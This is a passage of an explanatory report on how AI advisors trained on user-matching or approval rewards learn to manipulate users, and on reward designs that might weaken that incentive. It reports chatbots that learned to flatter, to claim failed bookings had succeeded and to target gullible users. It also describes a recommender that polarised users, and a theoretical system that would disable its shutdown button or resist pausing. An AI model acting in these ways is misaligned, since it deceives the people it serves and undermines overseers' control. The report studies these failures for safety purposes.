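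An agent trained by *Q-learning*, which estimates the reward from each action, cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. This happened because the agent usually repeated its last move, so it mostly cooperated after having cooperated (reward 0) and defected after having defected (reward −0.5). It therefore estimated that cooperating was about as rewarding as defecting, or more so.

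This weakens the protection a short horizon gives against cultivated reliance. A developer who sets γ to 0 intends training to ignore later rounds, but their effects may still influence what the advisor learns. If an advisor usually flatters its users, training may credit today's flattery with a benefit that came from the reliance it built last month. The experiment used a very simple game, so it shows that this failure can happen, but not how common it is.

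Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. Users became more interested in any topic the recommender put at the top of the page, and visited more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate faster, and users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused more change than equally accurate ones trained normally, but below 60% they caused less. Some change was inevitable because the researchers had built it into the simulation.

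### A recommender that polarised its users

The recommender suggests another possibility for an advisor, which is to make a user's preferences stronger and then cater to them. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) demonstrated this in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. Their recommender showed a simulated user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and scored whenever the user clicked. They trained it by Q-learning on five users:

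| User | Chance of clicking left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Articles from the other side made a partisan user more partisan, and so more likely to click on the next article from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on studies in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, though they greatly simplified the effect.

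The recommender learned to treat left-wing users in three phases. At first, it mostly showed them left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their preferences. From about the eighth article to the fifteenth, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half, it showed them left-wing articles, which they were now more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists what they liked, because it had no way to polarise them. It used the same three phases on partisan users it had not been trained on.

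A rough calculation shows how this can increase total clicks. If the recommender showed the strong left-wing user only left-wing articles, and the user's preferences stayed the same, it would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks on average. Suppose instead that seven right-wing articles were enough to raise the left-wing click rate to 0.75. The recommender would then get an average of 0.7 clicks from those seven articles and 23 × 0.75 = 17.25 from the rest, or about 18 in total.

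Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the recommender with a rule that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. The rule earned almost as much total reward, although its random choices would also have polarised users a little. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise every time the researchers retrained it. A small difference in reward can be enough to teach a system such behaviour if training continues for long enough. This matters for the job advisor, which gains only slightly more by letting an offer lapse than by asking questions.

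Of the experiments described so far, this one comes closest to a matching reward, because a click means that the user did what the recommender suggested. The recommender also combined forecasting with steering. It first learned which way each user leaned, then pushed them further in that direction. But Kasirzadeh and Evans used an environment where users were easy to polarise, and a learning method that, given enough training, is certain to find the best policy in a problem this small. The same strategy would be much harder to discover for a language model that interacts with each user only a few times.

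They also propose a definition that helps separate steering from ordinary personalisation. A recommender exploits *user tampering* if it would have learned a different policy had its recommendations not affected users' later preferences. A developer with a good simulator could apply the same test to the job advisor by training one copy where its messages can change what users want and another where they can't. If only the first copy learns to exaggerate a user's preferences, it is probably doing so to make her more predictable.

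### Chatbots trained on users' approval

Language models have since learned similar behaviour from simulated users' ratings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developers had already trained to behave safely. They had it talk to users played by other language models, trained it on the positive and negative ratings those models gave, and repeated the process with the updated model.

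The conversations covered four kinds of request. In the therapy setting, users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence rated the chatbot highly when it encouraged them. Users in the political setting rewarded it for agreeing with them. In both settings, the chatbot learned to tell users what they wanted to hear. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the original model had rarely behaved that way.

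The booking setting shows how an advisor might cover up a failure. Users asked the chatbot to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool always returned an error that only the chatbot could see. Users gave poor ratings if it admitted the error. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, to act as if it hadn't tried yet, or to talk the user out of going, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

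This last tactic is particularly relevant to a matching reward. If the user can't reach the recommended outcome, an advisor that can revise its recommendation can still earn the reward by getting her to want something else and recommending that. If the developer has already recorded the recommendation, as in the job example, the advisor would lose the reward by talking her out of it.

In the fourth setting, a simulated user asked the chatbot whether to do something risky for the first time, such as smoking, and then decided. Users who went ahead enjoyed it and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, so the chatbot's reward depended on what users did after hearing its advice. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead.

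Williams and colleagues' chatbot earned more if a user smoked, whatever it had recommended. An advisor with a matching reward, which pays when the user's choice matches the advice, would earn the same whether she smoked or not, as long as she did what it recommended. If she was equally likely to do either, the matching reward would favor making her decision more certain, but it wouldn't favor the harmful option. Williams and colleagues call their setting unrealistic because every user who took the risk had a good experience.

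#### Targeting a small minority

Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of "gameable" users, whose ratings rewarded harmful advice. The descriptions of these users suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the others sounded independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and give them harmful advice while treating everyone else appropriately. It still learned to do this when the descriptions didn't say they were gullible.

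Such targeting would be hard to notice in an average. If 2% of users were gameable and the chatbot gave harmful advice to all of them but to nobody else, 98 out of 100 users would still get appropriate answers. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored no worse than the original model. As with performative power, the average can be low even when a few people are influenced a great deal. A matching reward could also favour targeting users whose choices are hard to predict.

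#### Training that hides the problem

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to stop the harmful behaviour while still training on user ratings. First, they mixed in examples of safe behaviour from other datasets. This did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests, so a developer who looked only at those scores might conclude the problem had gone away.

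The researchers also used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it judged harmful from the chatbot's training data. This often helped, but in the booking setting it changed the kind of deception. The chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead discouraged users from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch. Similarly, if a developer blocks only one kind of influence, the job advisor could switch to another.

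When Williams and colleagues asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. They call this *motivated reasoning*, after the human tendency to find reasons for what we already want to do. They caution that such text may not reflect how the model reached its answer, so it isn't good evidence that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone, or that an advisor claiming concern for the user is acting in her interest.

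#### What the experiment leaves open

Harmful behaviour also increased in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so the problem isn't limited to one small model. The more serious doubt is whether the results apply to real people, since all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues point out that testing this on real people would be expensive and could be unethical. They cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback taught models to mislead their human evaluators, though in lower-stakes tasks. The flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may be a real-world example.

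The experiment also doesn't show whether a patient advisor would cultivate reliance over hundreds of conversations, as Oberman's model predicts. Its conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and the chatbots didn't become much more harmful. Longer horizons may add little, or the training method may just have been unable to take advantage of them.

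### Reliance in real conversations

Studies of real users can show how often people rely on AI advice, but not necessarily why. The largest is by Sharma and colleagues, whose findings on user ratings appear above. It covers 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude during one week in December 2025. A language model rated the severity of the risk to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions in each conversation, using a four-level scale. When the researchers checked the model against human labels, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human ones.

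Severe risks were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorting the user's beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software. An advisor that helps people choose jobs or partners would therefore work in a much riskier area than the average chatbot.

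Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In about one conversation in 2,000, the user seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In about one in 5,500, the user had taken an action that didn't reflect their values. These are probably underestimates, because people don't always tell a chatbot how things turned out.

Some users depended on Claude for almost everything. In the most severe cases, they asked it whether to shower or eat first, dismissed other sources of help, and worried about running out of messages. Conversations with stronger signs of dependence were more likely to carry a risk of distortion, and those risks were more likely to have led to harm.

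This could have happened even if training hadn't taught Claude to cultivate dependence. People in a crisis may both seek more help and make worse decisions. Most users in the worrying conversations actively asked for verdicts, scripts or instructions, so much of the reliance may have started with them. Sharma and colleagues also saw only one conversation at a time, so they couldn't tell whether a user had become more dependent over several months.

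Among conversations that users rated, those with at least a moderate risk became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The increase coincided with the release of new Claude models, but different people may have been giving ratings, or users may have come to trust AI more. Without a comparison group that used a differently trained model, nobody can say how much of the increase came from training.

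Other evidence on advice-following has the same limitation. Participants in Luettgau and colleagues' study reported following AI advice, but people also follow advice from doctors and friends. The studies of fraction problems and colonoscopies tested for loss of skill, which can occur even with a tool that isn't rewarded when people rely on it. The table shows what each kind of comparison can establish.

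| Comparison | What a difference would show |
|---|---|
| People who use an advisor often and people who use it rarely | Reliance goes together with other differences between them |
| The same people before and after using an advisor | Their behaviour changed, perhaps for other reasons |
| People randomly assigned to an advisor or to none | Using the advisor changed their behaviour |
| People randomly assigned to advisors that differ only in their training reward | The reward changed how the advisor affected them |

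Only the last comparison can show that a training incentive caused people to rely on an advisor. Personalisation makes this harder to study, because people may rely more on an advisor that remembers them simply because its advice is better. An experiment would therefore need to give both advisors the same memory and access to the user's accounts, and change only the reward used in training.

### What a direct test would need

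None of the experiments above trained a language model on whether a user's outcome matched its recommendation. The polarising recommender had a similar reward but couldn't talk to users, and Williams and colleagues trained their chatbots on user approval instead. A direct test would reward an advisor when a user's outcome matches its recommendation and give it some way to change that outcome, such as access to the user's inbox.

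The match rate alone wouldn't reveal what such an advisor had learned. In the job example, asking questions and letting the start-up's offer lapse gave almost the same match rate, but they led to very different outcomes:

| What the advisor does | Match rate | Hospital | Start-up | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives no advice | n/a | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Asks questions first | 0.76 | 50% | 34% | 16% |
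| Lets the start-up's offer lapse | 0.77 | 77% | 0% | 23% |

Researchers could detect the second strategy by comparing advised users with a group that got no advice, because nobody advised in that way takes the start-up job. This comparison would not detect an advisor that strengthened everyone's existing preferences without changing the overall split. To detect that, researchers could privately ask all the users how strongly they preferred each job, before and after the advised group talked to the advisor.

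The test would also have to last long enough to detect a large effect that builds up slowly. In the earlier example of cultivated dependence, the first message that built reliance raised later match rates by only half a percentage point, from 50% to 50.5%. By the usual statistical rule of thumb, researchers would need roughly 160,000 people in each group to detect that change reliably. After 156 such messages, the match rate had risen to about 90%, a difference they could detect with a few dozen people in each group.

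Researchers could start with simulated users to avoid harming anyone. But they would have to decide how those users respond to flattery or a missed deadline, just as Kasirzadeh and Evans decided how their users responded to opposing views. Such a test could show whether an advisor learns to control users when it has a way to do so, but measuring how much control it could gain over real people would require a study with human participants. Participants could make low-stakes choices, such as which film to watch, while the researchers check that every option stays open.

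## Changes to reward and deployment that weaken the incentive

The matching reward favours control because the advisor can influence which job the user takes, and its reward depends on that job. A developer can avoid this by comparing the recommendation with something the advisor can't influence.

### Scoring against people the advisor didn't influence

Everitt and colleagues consider a recommender that could sway a user's opinions to make her clicks more predictable. They propose rewarding it for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts from her original opinions, rather than for her actual clicks. The recommender can still change her opinions, but doing so no longer affects its reward, so it has no instrumental control incentive on them.

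For the job advisor, the developer could train a model on job searches by people who had no advisor. The user fills in a questionnaire before the advisor's first message, and the model estimates from her answers how likely she is to take each job. The advisor's reward is the model's probability for the job it recommends. If the model also used what she said during the conversation, the advisor could raise its reward by asking leading questions.

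*Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a "counterfactual oracle", a question-answering system that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. A developer could apply this to an advisor by withholding a random tenth of its recommendations and rewarding it only when a withheld recommendation matches what the user does.

The table compares these rewards in the job-offer example. The last column applies if the advisor can still use the inbox when its recommendation goes unread.

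| What the advisor does | Matching reward | Reward from a model of unadvised users | Reward for unread advice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends the hospital | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Asks questions first | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Lets the start-up's offer lapse | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Gets her to rely on it more | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Removes both rival offers | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

With the model-based reward, the advisor gains only by learning about the user. If the developer withholds the advice from some users, the advisor gains nothing from their reliance on it, because they have no recommendation to follow, but it can still gain by letting their offers lapse. The developer would therefore have to suspend everything the advisor does for those users except asking a fixed set of questions. The advisor also mustn't know in advance which users won't see its advice. The developer should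 pick users who have never had its advice, since earlier conversations could have made their choices more predictable.

When only unread advice is scored, the advisor also no longer loses reward for a useful warning, such as the one that got the user to meet the start-up's deadline. The score depends only on people who never saw the warning, and everyone else still gets it.

Both methods have a serious drawback: they don't reward the advisor for helping. Its best policy is to name the job the user would have taken without it, which is a good forecast, but the user may have wanted advice. Withholding recommendations also leaves a tenth of users without help, and the other nine tenths contribute nothing to the reward. A model of unadvised users goes out of date, and the people needed to update it may become rare as more users consult AI advisors. Updating it with records of advised users would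 restore the incentive to steer, because the advisor has already influenced those users' choices.

Neither method forbids influence. Krueger and colleagues point out that a system with no incentive to influence people may still do so by accident. They often prefer removing the incentive to rewarding a system for keeping people's preferences fixed, because people should be able to change their minds when they hear good arguments.

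### Rewarding the value of the result

The developer could instead reward the advisor based on how good the user's job is for her. This gives the advisor a reason to help her, but it can still reward the advisor for controlling her.

Suppose the hospital job is worth 0.9 to her, the start-up 0.5 and the bank 0.4, and the developer can measure this. Choosing on her own, she gets an average of 0.68. If the advisor recommends the hospital and her reliance is 0.2, the average is 0.72. If it also removes the other two offers, the average is 0.90, so the advisor still gains by closing her options. It also still gains from her reliance, because each unit adds 0.9 − 0.68 = 0.22 to the reward, but the incentive to cultivate reliance is weaker. With the other numbers from the earlier example of cultivated dependence, the patience threshold rises from 0.80 to 0.90, and at a discount factor of 0.95,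 the advisor stops cultivating reliance at 0.52 instead of 0.79.

The user may like the result, since the advisor is pushing her towards the best job. But she can guarantee herself less as she relies on it more, and the job it pushes her towards depends on the developer's measure. If that measure counted only salary, and the bank paid best, the same advisor would push her towards the bank.

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2020) showed that a client can get the best action by letting an expert choose it and paying the expert in proportion to the client's resulting utility. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) objects that people find it hard to write down their utility function, and that the outcome may change what the client wants or her ability to report it. Krueger and colleagues similarly worry that a system trained on human feedback can improve its feedback by making people's preferences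 easier to satisfy. An advisor that taught the user to expect little from any job might get excellent ratings six months later. Hindsight ratings, as in the shopping experiments of Liang and colleagues, don't prevent this, because the advice has already changed the person giving the rating.

### Context swapping

An advisor benefits from influencing later decisions only if it is still there when they are made. Krueger and colleagues use this fact in *context swapping*, which trains several learners at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves every learner to the next copy after each step. If a learner gives up reward now to make its environment easier, the benefit goes to the learner that replaces it. A training method that copies the best performers therefore gives no advantage to the learner that gave up the reward.

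In the two simple tests, programs could guess high to make a later number predictable or cooperate with their future selves. Swapping reduced this behaviour to nearly the level seen in ordinary training. The main exception was a population of only ten learners, compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Swapping wasn't effective in the simulated news recommender, the test most like a real product, and Krueger and colleagues conclude that developers need other remedies.

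A developer could give the user a different version of the advisor for each decision. A version that built up her reliance would then raise its rivals' match rates. The versions have to be real competitors, because if she is moved between copies of one version, that version still benefits. Swapping also doesn't remove the incentive to make a single recommendation come true. The version that let the start-up's offer lapse still gets the reward when she is at the hospital six months later. The user also has to explain her situation to a new advisor every time.

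### Resetting the relationship

Oberman proves a more exact result about limiting the length of a relationship. In his model, a *reset* returns the user's reliance to zero after every τ rounds. A cultivating message in the first round costs the advisor c and then adds αη to its reward in each of the τ − 1 rounds that remain. If reliance doesn't fade during the session, the message pays when

αη(γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)) > c.

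Solving this for τ shows that cultivation pays only in sessions longer than

τ* = 1 + ln(ε̂) / ln(γ),

where ε̂ is the level of reliance at which the advisor would stop cultivating if there were no resets. Messages sent later have fewer rounds in which to pay off, so if the first message isn't worth sending, none of them is.

In the example with the matching reward, ε̂ is about 0.79 and γ is 0.95, so τ* is about 5.6. The first message costs 0.02. It brings in 0.018 over the rest of a five-round session and 0.021 over a six-round one, so cultivation pays in six rounds but not in five. The limit varies with how predictable the user is:

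| Own-choice probability (p) | Longest session in which cultivation doesn't pay |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 rounds |
| 0.5 | 5 rounds |
| 0.7 | 9 rounds |
| 0.9 | No limit |

A developer who sets one session length for all users has to choose it for the least predictable ones, and has to know how persuasive the advisor can be. If a message built reliance at a rate of 0.05 instead of 0.01, for the same loss of reward, cultivation would increase the advisor's total reward even in a two-round session with a user whose p is 0.5.

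Oberman describes the reset as a memory wipe, but deleting the advisor's record of a user's conversations doesn't break her habit of following its advice. If the reliance it built in one session lasts into the next, and the later session's reward counts, the advisor can still increase its reward by cultivating reliance. A real reset might require a long break or a different advisor.

Even a complete reset limits only the incentive to cultivate reliance, and the advisor can still gain influence within a session. If messages built reliance at a rate of 0.2, four messages would raise it from 0 to 0.59 by the fifth round. Resets also don't restore skills the user has lost, and they remove the memory and continuity that make an advisor useful.

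### Capping reliance

A cap on reliance would keep it below a fixed level ε̄ however the conversations went, so Oberman's earlier limit on the user's loss would stay at ε̄/(1 − γ)². But a cap doesn't remove the incentive to cultivate reliance. If it leaves room for at least one more cultivating message, the advisor gains from sending that message under the same conditions as before.

A cap also doesn't undo harm. To adapt Oberman's example, suppose the user has a professional licence that she can never get back if she gives it up. Her reliance stays at a cap of 5%, and every month the advisor recommends giving up the licence. The chance that she still has it after t months is 0.95^t, which is below half after 14 months and about 8% after 50. If the licence is worth 1 unit of value a month and γ is 0.9, she can expect to lose about 3.1 units out of 10, counting from the first month. This is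 within the cap's limit of 5, but limiting her reliance won't bring the licence back once it is gone. A reset has the same weakness, because the advisor can rebuild a little reliance in each session and repeat the recommendation.

Capping reliance can make other kinds of influence more attractive to the advisor. Letting the start-up's offer lapse raises the match rate by 0.17 when reliance is 0.2 and by 0.20 when reliance is 0.05. At the lower reliance, the user makes more of her own choices, so the advisor gains more by restricting them.

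Enforcing a cap would be difficult. A single check before launch isn't enough, since reliance may be zero on the first day and grow later. Checking messages one at a time can fail too. Oberman shows that every possible message passes a rule that forbids shifting the user's behaviour by more than her current level of reliance. He also warns that any institution enforcing the cap would consist of people who use AI advisors themselves.

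### Scoring predictors against each other

Hudson makes several predictors compete, which removes their incentive to influence the user's choice. They forecast what would follow from each option without recommending any, and the user decides.

Suppose she wants a promotion within two years, and her true chance is 50% at the hospital and 25% at the bank. A single predictor with a logarithmic score has an incentive to lie. If it reports the true chances, she chooses the hospital and its expected score is −0.69. If it puts the hospital's chance at 20%, she chooses the bank, where the result is easier to predict, and its expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if a client with one predictor always picks the option with the best forecast.

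In Hudson's scheme, each predictor's final score is its own accuracy score minus the average score of the others:

S_i = s_i − (average of s_j over the other predictors).

If one predictor gets the user to choose the bank, its forecast for the bank scores well, but so does its rival's, and the gain cancels out. The user can also protect herself by judging each job by its most favourable forecast. When one predictor gives the hospital 20% and an honest rival gives it 50%, she still chooses the hospital. The dishonest predictor's expected accuracy score is then −0.92 and its rival's is −0.69, so its expected final score is −0.22. If it instead exaggerated the bank's prospects to 60%, she would choose the bank, but the honest rival would score better on the bank.

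Hudson proves that with two or more predictors that all know the true probabilities, this arrangement leads the user to her best option in every equilibrium, and the forecasts for that option are honest. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can do this, so developers are unlikely to get such honesty by accident.

Hudson also tested competitive scoring in a small simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, where training could account for how each forecast changed the decision. Ordinarily trained predictors became most accurate about the action the decision maker took, because they influenced that choice. Their accuracy across all the actions fell sharply, and the decision maker's utility stopped improving early. Competitive scoring kept both accuracy and utility rising, and it also reduced manipulation that a predictor had already learned.

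An important advantage of this scheme over rewarding value is that the developer doesn't need to know what the user wants. However, it needs at least one extra predictor, and the user has to weigh the forecasts herself. The options also have to be specific enough. In Hudson's example, a diner asks only about restaurants, which leaves the predictor free to influence what the diner orders. Hudson proves that a user can search even a very long list of detailed options with few comparisons.

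However, the proof assumes that forecasts affect the outcome only through the user's choice of option. A predictor with access to her inbox could beat an honest rival by forecasting that she will leave the hospital within a year and then forwarding recruiters' messages to her until she does.

Competition also fails to weaken the incentive if the developer subtracts one advisor's matching reward from the other's. Suppose one advisor recommends the hospital and the other the start-up. The first gets 1 if she takes the hospital job and −1 if she takes the start-up job. Moving her from the start-up to the hospital raises the first advisor's reward by 2 instead of 1, so it has more reason to let the start-up's offer lapse.

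### Competition between companies

Competition for customers can also reduce the gain from steering. In a market model by Hardt and colleagues, performative power falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. The 4LP bound is then zero too, so the best steering policy does no better than the best forecaster. Outside options also reduce a firm's power. A monopoly can have a lot of power because people will go to almost any trouble that is outweighed by the service's value to them.

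AI advisors are unlikely to be perfect substitutes, because one that has known the user for years can help her in ways that a new one can't. This gives it some of a monopoly's power, and letting her take her history to a rival would reduce that power. But people in the model respond rationally to what a firm does, and a user can't leave an advisor because an offer lapsed if she never knew that it had.

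### Rewarding the user's own power

Instead of trying to make the advisor indifferent to control, a developer could reward it for preserving people's power. Heitzig and Potham design an objective for this. They measure one person's power as

log₂ of the sum of C² over all the goals she might have,

where C is her chance of achieving a goal if she pursues it, with a discount for delay. Squaring gives more weight to goals she can achieve reliably. The general formula allows other exponents above 1, but they argue that 2 is a natural choice.

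If we ignore delay and count each job as a possible goal, the user's power is 1.58 bits with all three offers open, the same as her empowerment, but only 1 bit if the start-up's offer lapses or the advisor hides it. If the advisor always recommends the hospital, her power also falls as she relies on the advisor more, from 1.19 bits at a reliance of 0.2 to 0.11 bits at 0.8. An advisor with this objective would therefore lose reward by taking the actions that raise the match rate.

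Dependence on a helpful advisor is harder to discourage. If the advisor recommends whichever job a user says she wants, she can achieve any of the three goals however much she relies on it, so her power stays at 1.58 bits. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system assume a small chance that it will start acting at random or even working to reduce people's power, which would give it an incentive to limit how much people depend on it.

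They also work out how such a system would behave in simple situations. It would ask for confirmation before an irreversible step. For example, if people gave the wrong order 10% of the time and delays did little harm, it would ask once before obeying. It would also limit the number of options it offered, because people make more mistakes when they have more to choose from. For someone who picks what she wants from two options 88% of the time, their formula gives about six options. To increase her power, a job advisor with this objective might therefore show her only six of fifty vacancies.

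An advisor that looks after only one person's power can reduce other people's. In Yang and colleagues' simulated grids, an assistant that maximised its user's empowerment disempowered a bystander in 43% of environments when it could only push boxes, and in 27% when it could move any box and freeze the bystander. For an assistant that tried to infer and serve the user's goals, the rate rose from 49% to 96% with the same added abilities. Yang and colleagues suspect that this second assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and froze the bystander to remove that noise, while the first already expected the bystander to move at random. An advisor to job-seekers could have a similar effect if it told a user with three offers to keep them all open for as long as possible, because other applicants would have to wait.

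Yang and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant for the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 environments where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached her goals significantly less often. The method would also be harder to use with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what each of them can do.

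Heitzig and Potham's objective covers everyone and gives the most weight to the people with the least power. A parameter, ξ, controls this weighting. If ξ is 2, taking away one person's last bit of power is never worthwhile, however much power it gives to three others who had one bit each.

These are predictions from theory, and Heitzig and Potham report no experiments. The system would need a good model of how people behave, because a mistaken one could lead it to harm people while calculating that it was helping them. Heitzig and Potham also expect some undesirable behaviour even if the model is accurate. The system might give people false beliefs about one another to help them coordinate, and it would usually disable a button that would destroy it. It would normally let people pause it, unless they would lose too much power while it was off. So the more a user depended on such an advisor,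 the more reason it would have to stop her from pausing it.
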